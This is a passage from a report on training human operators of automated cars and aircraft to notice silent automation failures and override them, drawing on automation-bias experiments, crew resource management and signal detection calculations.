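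The small scale of the evidence is a bigger worry. It comes from one laboratory and versions of one simulation, and the differences amount to a handful of people. Among students who had never seen the system give a wrong diagnosis, the share who followed one ranged from about a fifth to three-quarters across experiments, so none of these figures is a good forecast for another task. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which build up over months or years at work had to develop within hours in their laboratory.

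Seeing a failure isn't always enough, either. People who had watched Robinette and colleagues' robot navigate badly still followed it when the alarm went off. That fits the Berlin pattern if they treated guiding someone to a meeting room and leading them out of a fire as separate abilities, but there are other explanations.

The evidence suggests that letting trainees see the automation fail reduces automation bias for the kind of failure they have seen, for at least an hour or two. The 2010 statement does not allow for even this limited effect.

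### Failures that trainees can see coming

Airline pilots have practised failures in simulators for decades, but drills that become predictable can leave them less prepared for a failure they don't expect. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies covered by their regular training. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when an emergency was presented in the usual way, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

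The pilots had practised the response many times but had seldom had to recognise the problem, because they knew before each session what was coming. Similarly, a driver who knows that the car will fail in the next run only has to wait for the lorry and press the brake. She practises the last steps of an override, but not noticing the problem or doubting the automation.

Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, compared two ways of training pilots to handle faults that made an unfamiliar aircraft hard to control. Ten pilots practised with the faults in an unpredictable and varied form, and another ten practised with the same faults in a predictable form. The pilots with unpredictable training took longer to identify the faults during practice, but they did better in a surprise test that required them to apply what they had learned. How smoothly practice went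 was therefore a misleading measure of which course prepared the pilots better.

Both experiments concern faults in the aircraft, and the pilots were professionals who expected regular testing. But the risk of a predictable drill should be at least as great in a course on silent failures, where nearly all of the difficulty is in noticing the failure.

### What changes in a car

With the aid, the Berlin students took between 21 and 29 seconds on average to identify a fault, while the Volvo drivers had about three seconds after the obstacle came into full view. Better checking habits can help a driver see trouble earlier, but the Berlin results can't show that seeing the automation fail in training makes drivers fast enough to take over in time.

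Checking also took the students little more than a click, and they could reject a diagnosis without endangering anybody. Watching the road takes a driver little effort too, but braking may be dangerous. An experiment in which people looked up more readings is therefore very weak evidence about whether drivers would start to brake when they shouldn't.

It is also unclear how drivers would divide up what a car does. The aid's alarm and diagnosis were clearly separate functions, but a driver may think of the car as one system, and distrust might then spread more than it did in Berlin. Or she may divide it more finely and, after seeing the car miss a lorry, conclude only that it misses lorries. DeGuzman and Donmez's responsibility video helped most with events it had covered, which hints that what drivers learn may be somewhat narrow.

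Ebadi and Roberts's slide course resembles failure exposure, but its trainees clicked through snapshots with no car to rely on. The students in Berlin had worked with the aid and come to depend on it before it failed. A simulator or track session should also give drivers time to develop that reliance before a failure.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below is for a safety operator who supervises a level 3 prototype. It is extrapolated from the Berlin and pilot experiments and needs testing like any other course. Sessions are a week apart, and each has 12 simulator runs, most about five minutes long.

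| Run | What the car does | Right response | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | Keeps its speed towards a stopped vehicle and displays a clear path | Brake or steer, unprompted | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong manoeuvre | Signals and starts to move into an occupied lane | Hold the lane and take over | 1 | 1 |
| Absent takeover request | Enters roadworks it cannot handle and gives no signal | Take over before the cones | 1 | 1 |
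| Proper takeover request | Asks in good time | Use the practised handover | 2 | 1 |
| Fault-free but alarming | Brakes later than most people would, with room to spare | Be ready and leave it alone | 3 | 4 |
| Fault-free and uneventful | Drives normally | Keep watching | 4 | 4 |

Each kind of failure has its own runs because the Berlin students didn't apply what they learned from one kind to another. The wrong manoeuvre needs particular care because the operator has to look in a mirror or over her shoulder to catch it, and people tend to skip the checks that take the most effort. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complicated ones, which they could verify only by adjusting the system and watching what happened. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs skipped the most checks.

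The trainer shuffles the order of the runs for each trainee and doesn't reveal how many will contain a failure. She also changes the details, so the automation misses a lorry in one session and a car with no lights in the other. If the hazard were always a white van after a bend, trainees would learn to brake for that one situation. At least one failure comes after half an hour of trouble-free driving, about as long as the Volvo drivers had before they met the obstacle.

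After every failure, the trainer tells the operator what went wrong, even if there was no collision. A car that drifts towards an occupied lane may avoid a collision only because the other driver slows down, and an operator who was looking elsewhere would think the run had gone well.

The trainer also pauses a few of the fault-free runs and asks the operator what the vehicle ahead was doing and what was in the next lane. An operator who looked but can't answer needs help with attention, not more reminders to look. The trainer doesn't pause the failure runs, because the operator needs to practise driving on after a failure. Berlin students whose aid did the repairs for them got no better at stabilising the system by hand, while students who made the repairs themselves improved.

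Training for private drivers of level 2 cars can keep the missed hazard and the wrong manoeuvre unchanged. The absent takeover request could be replaced with steering that switches itself off with only a small change on the dashboard. SAE doesn't expect private drivers of level 3 cars to notice a hazard that the car has missed, and drilling them to look for one would teach them to supervise a car sold on the promise that they don't have to. They could instead practise responding to a failure they can feel, such as a burst tyre.

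### The risk of teaching distrust

Six of the 24 runs (25%) contain a failure. Bahner and colleagues used a rate of 20% in training. No car on sale fails nearly that often. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe some automation failures as so rare that a typical user will never encounter one. A trainee who assumed that cars on the road fail as often as the simulator would expect far too many failures.

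Signal detection theory, the source of the sensitivity measure d′, shows how far this could mislead her. Let p be the share of worrying situations in which the car really is failing, N the cost of a needless override and M the cost of a missed one. To keep the total cost down, she should override when what she sees is at least L times as likely if the car is failing as it is if the car is coping, where

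L = ((1 − p) / p) × (N / M).

Suppose a missed override is 500 times as harmful as a needless one, and the car fails in 1 of every 1,000 worrying situations. A trainee should then brake when the evidence is at least about twice as likely if the car is failing as if it is coping. In a simulator where the car fails in a quarter of these situations, she should brake unless the evidence is more than about 167 times as likely if the car is coping, so in practice she should brake at almost anything. The figures are invented, but a trainee who adapted perfectly to such a course would brake dangerously often in real traffic.

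People don't adapt perfectly, and Skitka's students relied on an aid even though they underestimated it. But the risk is clearly that people will trust automation less than it deserves. The National Academies slides also list this opposite of complacency, in which people ignore the automation or turn it off.

The seven alarming but fault-free runs are meant to limit this. They add worrying situations that the car handles, and they test restraint if the trainer also scores needless overrides as errors. Even with these runs, the car fails in 6 of 13 worrying situations, far more often than on the road. Adding enough fault-free runs to match the road would take months.

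The trainer has to tell operators that she packed the failures together to save time, and give them the manufacturer's figure for how often failures really happen, if there is one. It is uncertain whether people can keep that figure in mind after watching the car fail six times, given how little the Berlin students gained from being told things. A better check is to put operators back in an ordinary car with an instructor for the first few days and see whether they brake unnecessarily.

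## Using crew resource management

Dana, the safety operator who hit the cones, probably waited because her manager had told her that the car coped the day before. More simulated failures would do little about that. Her trainer booked a crew resource management (CRM) session to address this part of the problem. The session borrows from courses that teach airline crews to challenge a senior colleague who is about to make a mistake.

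### An hour's fuel

By the 1970s, mechanical failures caused far fewer airline accidents than before, and most new accidents involved crew mistakes. One of the crashes that led to crew resource management (CRM) happened on 28 December 1978. *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a case study from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes it in detail.

As United Airlines Flight 173 approached Portland, Oregon, a corroded part failed and one side of the landing gear dropped with an unusual noise. The crew couldn't tell whether the wheels had locked, so the captain held at 5,000 feet while they investigated and prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing. About an hour later, the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people on board died.

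When the hold began, the tanks contained about 13,300 pounds of fuel, and investigators estimated that the engines burned 220 pounds a minute. After 38 minutes the captain asked for a landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna --- really run us low on fuel here." The first engine failed sixteen minutes later.

His remark was much like Dana's question about the cones. It conveyed some worry but left the captain to do the arithmetic. By the investigators' figures, the aircraft then had roughly 22 minutes of fuel, so after another fifteen it would have had about seven. "In fifteen minutes we'll have seven minutes' fuel" would have been much harder to ignore.

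The flight engineer may not have known how soon the fuel would run out. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's remarks about it. It also said that the other two crew members had failed either to grasp how serious the situation was or to get their concern across. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nobody in the cockpit worked out how many minutes of flying the fuel would allow, and the flight engineer seemed as surprised as the captain when the engines began to fail. The crew needed a habit of checking the fuel together as well as training in assertiveness, which would not have supplied the missing calculation.

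The NTSB reported that the crew had lacked "assertiveness", according to Portland Monthly (2013), and its recommendations included changes to crew training. United adopted crew resource management (CRM) in 1981, two years after a NASA workshop. Other airlines soon followed, and CRM later became a legal requirement.

### What a course teaches

Early courses were not very practical. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe them in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* as classroom seminars on personality and leadership style, with much of the content borrowed from business schools. Pilots did not like them much. Trainers hoped to change attitudes but had trouble measuring any change or getting it to carry over to the cockpit. Over the next two decades, airlines shifted the training towards behaviour that an instructor can see and mark, such as whether the first officer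 says aloud that the aircraft is off course.

Pilots who have never met can work together within minutes because each knows the standard procedures and what the other is supposed to do. One flies and the other monitors, and they say so if they swap. Before the flight, the captain briefs the crew on the day's threats, such as bad weather or an inexperienced crew member. If something goes wrong and one of them becomes overloaded, the captain reassigns some of the work out loud, so that everyone knows who is talking to air traffic control.

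Cross-checking follows a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". At an unfamiliar airport, the pilot who is steering says "I intend to turn right" well before the turn. The other pilot compares this with the cleared route and confirms it or objects, and then both watch that the aircraft turns right. They do the same when they change the autopilot's mode. The routine gives the monitoring pilot time to object before the action begins, when an objection disrupts little.

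Crews also learn to persist. Someone with important information is supposed to keep trying until it has got through, perhaps by changing tone, using a standard phrase or touching the other person's arm. Many courses arrange these attempts as a graded challenge, in which each step is harder to brush aside than the last. On Flight 173, the steps might have been:

1. "How much fuel do you want to land with?"
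2. "In fifteen minutes we'll have about seven minutes' fuel left."
3. "We have to turn for the airport now."

CRM teaches captains to ask "what is right, not who is right", although one person remains in charge. It also teaches everyone to expect mistakes. Earlier generations of pilots tended to play down their errors because admitting one hurt them professionally and socially. A modern crew assumes that each member will make mistakes and that the others will catch them before they do harm.

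Pilots then practise all this in full flight simulators, on scenarios that test flying and teamwork at the same time, and review the session in a debriefing.

### Practising assertiveness and hearing about it

The early seminars assumed that pilots who came to believe in speaking up would do so. *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness* (Smith-Jentsch et al., 1996) tested a similar assumption with 60 college students, comparing training aimed at attitudes with training in the skill of being assertive. Both improved attitudes towards assertive team members, but students' behaviour changed only with practice and feedback. A trainer who gave out a questionnaire after a good lecture would therefore have seen encouraging results from people who were no more likely to object than before.

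Smith-Jentsch and colleagues counted fairly ordinary behaviour as assertive, including raising a possible problem, stating an opinion and sticking to it, suggesting a solution, starting an action, and asking for help. By this standard, Dana was briefly assertive at four seconds, when she asked about the cones, but she did not stick to her opinion after her manager replied.

Two more studies in the same paper are relevant to hiring. One, of 149 students, found that only some dimensions of assertiveness relate to performance in a team task. Taking the lead and thinking independently did, whereas standing up for one's own interests was largely a separate trait. The other, of 225 business students, found that ratings of the same behaviour agreed to different degrees depending on whether the questions concerned friends, strangers or colleagues. Somebody who readily complains in a restaurant may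 therefore not speak up to a senior engineer. A company that wants to select assertive safety operators should ask candidates how they behave at work or, better, watch them work.

Practice costs more than a lecture. It takes longer, and staff who can present slides may not be able to run a role-play or tell a trainee tactfully that she gave in too soon. Smith-Jentsch's results suggest that the money should be spent on practice. But the participants were college students, who risked little by disagreeing with a teammate in an experiment, so we should expect practice to achieve less with an operator whose manager decides her pay.

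### Attitudes, behaviour and accidents

Reviewers often use D. L. Kirkpatrick's scheme, which separates four effects of training: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, how they behaved afterwards, and what the organisation gained. For an airline, that gain is mainly fewer accidents.

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour in the intended direction. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 accounts, which also covered medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, even within a single industry. Neither review could establish whether CRM had improved safety.

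O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined the results of 16 evaluations. Trainees rated CRM 4 out of 5 on average, and the training had large effects on them. The evaluations measured reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, so they don't show whether the training affects accidents. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, reviewed its use in emergency and other acute hospital care and called for more precise measures, stronger study designs and longer follow-up.

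It would be difficult to get much better evidence from accident data, because airline crashes are rare and US airlines must now provide CRM, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. It is reasonable to believe that crews who share information crash less often, and Flight 173 illustrates how sharing it could prevent a crash. But the evidence for CRM mostly shows that people like it and, with practice, often behave differently.

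### A second person at the same display

Better teamwork might not help if both team members trust the automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using the same flying task as in Skitka's experiment on unannounced events.

Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair was the pilot, who kept the circle centred and pressed all the buttons. The other was the co-pilot, who helped watch for events and had 75 two-digit multiplications to do, in place of navigation and radio work. As in her other experiment, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

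Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference. They followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and pairs again did no better than individuals.

Skitka also compared three kinds of instruction. She told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and another that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about automation bias, including omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

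| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and this is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

The lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third, though students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. The explanation seems to be what helped, because neither the order to check by itself nor adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had a significant effect.

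None of the instructions reduced omission errors. A student can see a wrong directive on the screen, which may prompt her to recall her training, but when the aid misses an event, no message appears and she has to remember to check the gauges unprompted. However, the Berlin students who had seen an aid miss faults during training became better at catching them. For hazards that the car misses, failure exposure therefore looks like a better use of time than a talk about bias.

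In a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, professional pilots working in two-person crews also showed automation bias. No pilots worked alone for comparison, so the results don't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Why the co-pilot added so little

If each student misses 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), and the two members of a pair miss events independently, adding a co-pilot should reduce the misses to about 10% (0.57 out of 6). Given how widely the scores varied, the experiment was large enough that a drop of this size would very probably have shown up. So the co-pilots either missed the same events as the pilots, hardly watched, or saw events but did not speak up in time.

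The first of these is likely because both students looked at the same screen, and the aid's messages were its most noticeable feature. When no message appeared, neither student had any particular reason to look at the gauges, so they could agree with each other and both be wrong.

People also tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. Conditions in Skitka's own study favored loafing, because she made both students in each pair responsible for watching everything and neither responsible for any one gauge. The co-pilot's arithmetic probably made monitoring harder too.

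These pairs hadn't been taught CRM, practised challenging each other or agreed who would watch what. The experiment is therefore good evidence against simply adding a person, but weak evidence about trained crews. It also doesn't justify removing the second person, because a student doing sums is a poor substitute for a colleague whose job is to watch. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars before one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

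### Treating the automation as a teammate

Shively and colleagues, from NASA and San Jose State University, propose extending CRM to include the automation. They argue that some systems can now suggest plans and monitor their users, and that crews would get more out of such a system by working with it as they would with a colleague.

The proposal has two main parts. The first is a channel that lets people and automation exchange information. When a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot may have more information than the automation about the hospitals near each airport, and needs a way to enter it. The second is a set of "working agreements", set in advance, about who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, then prompt the pilot to decide whether to continue.

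Most CRM skills have a counterpart in work with automation. For example, the crew brief the automation before a flight. The pilot can enter a plan and get an estimate of its risk and fuel use, and when the automation recommends a plan, it also displays its reasons and confidence level. Shively and colleagues point out that fear won't stop automation from raising a concern, as it might a junior pilot. Getting the human to listen is harder, and they wonder what automation could use in place of a touch on the shoulder.

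In a car, this could help when the automation detects some sign that it is in difficulty, but it would help much less with a silent failure. A car that misclassifies a row of cones as empty road will not report a problem, and any confidence figure it displays may well be high. Shively and colleagues do want people to monitor the automation as closely as it monitors them, and a display of what the car has detected would at least give the operator something to compare with the road.

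They expect the human to remain in charge, but would let the automation take control in extreme cases, for instance if the pilot is incapacitated or leaves the planned route without a plausible explanation. A company that copied this exception would have to tell operators exactly when it applies. Otherwise an operator might hesitate to override because she wasn't sure it would work.

The NASA paper makes a proposal but reports no test of it. The word "teammate" calls for some caution, because the students who felt that Skitka's aid let them off-load responsibility also missed more events. An operator who thinks of the car as a capable colleague may feel entitled to leave some of the watching to it.

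Phillips, Sebok and Grome (2025), in *Design, Development, and Evaluation of a Crew Resource Management Learning Experience*, built a prototype CRM course for American freight railways. They based it partly on 50 reports of accidents and near misses and on interviews with train crews and dispatchers, who described an "us versus them" attitude between the two groups. In earlier simulator studies, train crews had failed to notice mistakes in setting up the automation or switching between its modes. Phillips and colleagues thought that crews might have caught some of these mistakes by calling out and cross-checking each change.

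Six engineers and conductors tried the course in person, and three dispatchers joined by video. The designers had aimed for an hour at most, but the course took six hours, even with two scenarios instead of the planned five. The trainees rated its relevance at 9.2 out of 10. They gave it 2.2 out of 5 for helping them understand the role of automation, by far the lowest score, and asked the designers to remove the references to "automation as a teammate". Phillips and colleagues changed "team member" to "resource" throughout.

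Three months later, the rating for confidence in communicating with the team had risen from 3.8 to 4.5. Only a little over half of the trainees came to the follow-up meeting, and the original survey was anonymous, so the rise may only reflect that more enthusiastic trainees were more likely to attend. One engineer said he had used assertiveness to improve safety in his cab. Phillips and colleagues wanted to improve the course and did not measure whether the trainees performed better. They describe CRM's success in aviation as proven, but the reviews of its effect on safety could not establish that.

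### A script for two people in a test vehicle

Dana and her manager need something much shorter than an airline course. The following script adapts cockpit practice to their level 4 prototype. The evidence for it comes from cockpits, laboratories and other workplaces, not cars, so a company that adopts it should treat it as a trial.

Skitka's study of pairs suggests that Dana and her manager should watch different things, because if both watch the display, neither will see a hazard it doesn't show. Dana sits at the controls and watches the road and mirrors. Her manager watches the display and reads out what the car is about to do. If he says "staying in lane" while she sees cones in that lane, the contradiction is obvious to both of them, even though the car has given no warning.

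Only Dana watches the road while her manager monitors the display. If she has to look away, she says "eyes down", and he looks up until she says "eyes up". He took over her note-taking after the collision, but writing notes would now distract him from the display, so he dictates them or waits until the vehicle has stopped.

| Situation | Who speaks | Words | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is about to change lane or speed, or continue past a hazard | Manager | "Moving left", "slowing", "staying in lane" | Dana compares this with the road |
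| Dana sees something the car may have missed | Dana | "Check cones" | Her manager answers "shown" or "not shown", and nothing else |
| He answers "not shown", or doesn't answer within a second | Nobody | None | Dana takes over |
| Either of them thinks a collision is close | Either | "Stop" | Dana takes over at once and asks why afterwards |
| Dana has taken over | Dana | "I have it" | Her manager watches the traffic behind |

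The restriction on his answer is meant to rule out "it handled them fine yesterday". He may know a great deal about the car, but its success yesterday doesn't show her whether it has detected these particular cones, whereas the display does, at least roughly.

Suppose they meet the same cones again at 30 mph, and the cones come into view seven seconds ahead. At six seconds Dana says "check cones", and at five her manager says "not shown". She brakes half a second later, about 60 metres from the first cone, and stops with more than 35 metres to spare. If he had said "shown", she would have kept her foot over the brake and waited to see whether the car slowed. She would still have needed a deadline for braking, such as three seconds before the cones, because a car can detect an object and fail to brake for it.

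A full graded challenge would take too long here. The crew of Flight 173 had sixteen minutes between the flight engineer's remark and the first engine failure, but Dana has a few seconds, so the script has only one step between doubt and action. Even that is too slow on a fast road. At 70 mph, the car travels nearly 80 metres in the two and a half seconds it takes to look, ask and answer, and then needs about 96 more to stop. Dana never needs permission to take over, whatever the speed, and on a fast road she should do so before talking unless the hazard is still a long way off.

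"Stop" means that she takes control and slows the car, using the traffic behind to judge how hard to brake. Only she touches the controls, because two people acting at once may brake and swerve in ways neither intended. If the vehicle has a second brake pedal, her manager may use it when he has said "stop" and she hasn't responded.

Allowing either person to order a stop also leads to more needless stops. Suppose each of them would miss 20% of real hazards and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless scenes, independently of the other. Together they would miss only 4% of the hazards but stop in almost 10% of the harmless scenes. The question "check cones" is partly meant to limit this, since it lets Dana voice a doubt without braking. They should keep "stop" for when there is no time to ask.

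They have to practise the script, preferably in a simulator. Judging by Smith-Jentsch's students, hearing it explained won't be enough. In some runs the trainer has the manager break the rules by reassuring Dana, who has to take over anyway. In others the car detects the cones and slows properly, so she practises leaving it alone. They also swap seats, so the manager gets some experience of deciding in a second and a half while someone next to him is talking.

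After each session, Dana and the manager go through the recording together. Dana speaks first, because she may change her account to fit his if he starts. They review needless stops the same way as late ones, by working out what misled them. If the manager sighs at the needless ones, Dana will notice, and she may well wait before stopping the next time she sees cones.

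## Testing whether the training worked

After a few sessions with the script, Dana takes over sooner when there are cones in her lane. Her trainer can't tell from this alone whether the course worked, because she may also be taking over sooner for shadows and parked vans. To mark a test fairly, the trainer first has to decide which overrides were right.

### When an override is right

An operator should override when the chance that the system is failing, times the cost of not acting, exceeds the chance that it is coping, times the cost of acting needlessly. If q is the chance that it is failing, judged from everything she can see, and M and N are again the costs of a missed and a needless override, she should act when

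q × M > (1 − q) × N.

Take the driver of a level 2 car doing 70 mph who sees a queue ahead while the car holds its speed. Suppose that running into the queue costs 500 and braking hard for nothing on an empty road costs 1, the same ratio as in the failure exposure example. This driver has a van close behind her. If hard braking has a one in ten chance of bringing the van into the back of her car, at a cost of 250, a needless hard brake now costs about 25. (The van also lowers M a little, since it can hit her when she is right to brake, but not by enough to matter here.)

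At first she thinks there is a 2% chance that the car has missed the queue. The expected harm is 0.02 × 500 = 10 if she does nothing and 0.98 × 25 = 24.5 if she brakes hard, so she shouldn't brake hard yet. But she can brake lightly, which gives the van time to respond and does a harm of only about 1 if it's needless. Light braking would be worth doing even if it prevented just half the harm of a crash.

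A second later she is 31 metres closer, the car still hasn't slowed, and she puts the chance of failure at 30%. The expected loss is now 150 if she doesn't act and 17.5 if she brakes hard, so she should brake hard despite the van. With these figures, hard braking becomes worthwhile when the chance of failure reaches 0.2% on an empty road and 4.8% with the van there.

The trainer, rather than the operator at the wheel, does this calculation beforehand to decide which test scenes call for an override. It requires judging how bad each outcome would be, so it helps to have two or three experienced people label the scenes separately and to drop any scene they disagree about. A sensible override can also turn out to be needless, as this driver's would have if the car had begun to slow just after she braked. One scene is therefore weak evidence of her skill, and the trainer needs her results from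 many.

### Willing or discerning

The trainer can score the results with d′, the measure of sensitivity from the dashcam tests, counting correct overrides as hits and needless ones as false alarms. Suppose that before training, operators override in 60% of failures and 5% of fault-free scenes. Their d′ is z(60%) − z(5%) = 0.253 − (−1.645), or about 1.9. The table compares them with graduates of two hypothetical courses. The last two columns give the expected harm over 1,000 worrying situations, counting a missed failure as 500 units of harm and a needless override as 1. The first of these columns is for a car that is failing in one of the 1,000 situations, and the second is for an early prototype that is failing in 100.

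| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Harm, 1 failure in 1,000 | Harm, 100 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 250 | 20,045 |
| Course that makes people more willing | 85% | 20% | 1.9 | 275 | 7,680 |
| Course that improves judgement | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 125 | 7,545 |

A trainer who tested operators only on system failures would give both courses the same mark. Making operators more willing to override is nearly as good as improving their judgement if they supervise the prototype. But for someone driving the mature car, extra willingness alone is slightly worse than no course, and it would be much worse if a van were close behind every time.

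The calculation resembles one that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) developed in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* as a simple way to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their method uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur. A trainer can use it to compare trained and untrained people instead, but will need the same information, including a failure rate that manufacturers may not publish.

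The fault-free scenes have to look alarming, or everyone will score close to zero false alarms and d′ will overstate how well the training worked. Ebadi and Roberts's slide course had this weakness. A trainee who catches ten failures out of ten has an infinite d′, because z has no finite value at 100%. The usual fix is to add half a hit and one scene to the count, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

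### What to record

Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on level 3 takeovers, published between 2009 and early 2020, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. "Takeover time" always started with the request, but researchers stopped the clock at ten different points. One team stopped it when the steering wheel had turned 0.25 degrees, and another waited for 10 degrees. Brake pedal thresholds ranged from 0.036% to 10% of the pedal's travel. The same drivers would have shorter times under some of these thresholds than others, so a trainer who compares her graduates with published times has to use the same threshold. The most common choice is 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel.

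Quality measures varied just as much. Nineteen papers reported how much the car wandered in its lane, and 17 reported the shortest time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Only seven counted collisions. Cao and colleagues excluded 21 of the 107 papers they read in full because those papers reported no objective measure of quality.

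Reaction times are poor evidence that training worked, although people like them because a computer can log them and everyone understands them. According to work cited by Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get their hands to the wheel hardly changes from one scenario to another, probably because it is close to a reflex. A slow takeover also does not necessarily mean that the driving afterwards will be worse.

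Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, show how an average time can hide what went wrong. On a Volvo test track, 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, then took over before a zone of traffic cones. They averaged 3.53 seconds to switch off the automation after a 14-minute stretch, about half a second longer than after a short one. Four of the drivers had failed at their first attempt because they clicked two buttons instead of holding them down for the required 0.6 seconds. Without those four, the average was 3.12 seconds. From the overall average alone, the delay could be mistaken for an effect of drowsiness. More practice with the buttons, or better buttons, might have helped.

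When the automation fails silently, it issues no takeover request, so the trainer cannot measure response time from one. The trainer can instead record the margin, which is the time to collision when the operator first steers or brakes. A driver who brakes 60 metres from a stationary lorry at 30 metres a second has a margin of two seconds, whether she noticed the lorry early and hesitated or noticed it late and acted at once. To tell these cases apart, the trainer also needs to know where she was looking and what she was thinking.

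| Part of the override | What to record | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | When her eyes reach the hazard; time spent looking at the road beforehand | Whether she took in what she saw |
| Doubting the system | Her answer, straight afterwards, to "What did you expect the car to do?" | What she would have said before the outcome was clear |
| Deciding | Hits and false alarms | Whether she acted in time or smoothly |
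| Acting | Time to collision at her first input | Danger from the side or behind |
| Driving on | Hardest braking, sharpest swerve, smallest gap to the vehicle behind | Whether a gentler response would have been enough |

Tests should include the gap to the vehicle behind because most published safety margins concern the obstacle ahead. A driver who brakes hard will score well on those margins even if the vehicle behind has to swerve. Recording should continue for at least 15 seconds after the driver takes over, since drivers on real roads have needed at least that long to return to their normal pattern of watching the road.

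A trainer who uses software written for takeover studies should check which data it excludes. In an experiment with 57 drivers, Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because the drivers had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched modes. That was reasonable in a study of responses to requests, but in a test of overriding, taking control before a request may be the best result.

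### The first silent failure happens once

A driver can be tested only once before she has experienced a silent failure, because the test itself exposes her to one. In the Berlin laboratory, most students who had only heard a warning missed the first unannounced fault, but most of them caught the second. Testing the same people before and after a course will therefore show an improvement even if the course taught them nothing.

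The trainer needs to assign operators at random to two groups. One takes the course, and the other gets whatever operators get now, such as the manual or a briefing. Each person then meets one unexpected silent failure, and the trainer compares how many in each group missed it. If the course includes failure exposure, the failure in the test should differ from the ones practised in the course. Otherwise the trainer will only find out that the operators remember those failures.

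The comparison group should spend as long in the simulator as the trained group, with the automation working properly. People get quicker at takeovers with repetition, and a group new to the simulator may do badly because it is still getting used to the controls. Familiarity with the scene also matters. The drivers on Volvo's track steered round the cones at least as early after automation as when driving by hand, but they had already driven through the same cones in practice.

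The operators shouldn't know what the test is for. Pipkorn and colleagues told their drivers that they were evaluating the experience of automated driving in traffic jams, which was vague enough not to alert them. Trainers who conceal the purpose should explain it to the operators afterwards and ask them not to discuss the test with colleagues who haven't taken it.

This single event isn't enough to calculate d′, which requires hit and false-alarm rates from many scenes. The trainer can run more scenes afterwards, but only the first failure tests whether operators were already alert, because after it they know that the car may fail. The later scenes measure how well alert operators tell failures from harmless situations.

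### How many people a test needs

With one failure per person, each result is a yes or a no, and it takes a lot of them to detect a difference. In Volvo's track test, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Suppose that a new course would halve this to 14%. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who miss the override without and with the course, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

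n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.322 / 0.0196, or about 130 people in each group.

| Missed overrides without the course | With the course | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 4% | 33 |
| 28% | 14% | 129 |
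| 28% | 21% | 589 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |

The groups in the drill studies were much smaller than this. Shaw and colleagues, for example, compared 11 drivers with 13. Those experiments measured things like mirror checks, which give much more information per person than a yes-or-no outcome. With 16 people in each group, a test of missed overrides would have only about a one in six chance of detecting that a course had halved them, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence that the course had failed.

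A trainer who can't find 260 people can choose a harder scene that about half of untrained people miss. Then 55 people in each group would be enough to detect a halving of the miss rate, though the result would apply to unusually hard scenes. She can also compare margins instead of counting misses. Or several companies can run the same test and pool their results, which is probably the only way to test enough safety operators.

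Testing the same 260 people can also show whether the course made them too quick to override, if each faces an alarming but fault-free scene before the failure. The test would have a good chance of detecting a rise in needless overrides from 5% to 15%, but would probably miss a rise to 8%. By the costs used above, a rise of even 7 percentage points would cancel the benefit of halving missed overrides if the car is failing in only one of every 1,000 worrying situations.

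### Whether it lasts

Almost everything known about training people to override automation comes from tests given within about a day of the course. Yao waited a week, but found no clear effect of her drill to begin with. The Berlin students who had seen the aid fail were still checking it carefully two hours later, but no one knows whether they would have done so after three months.

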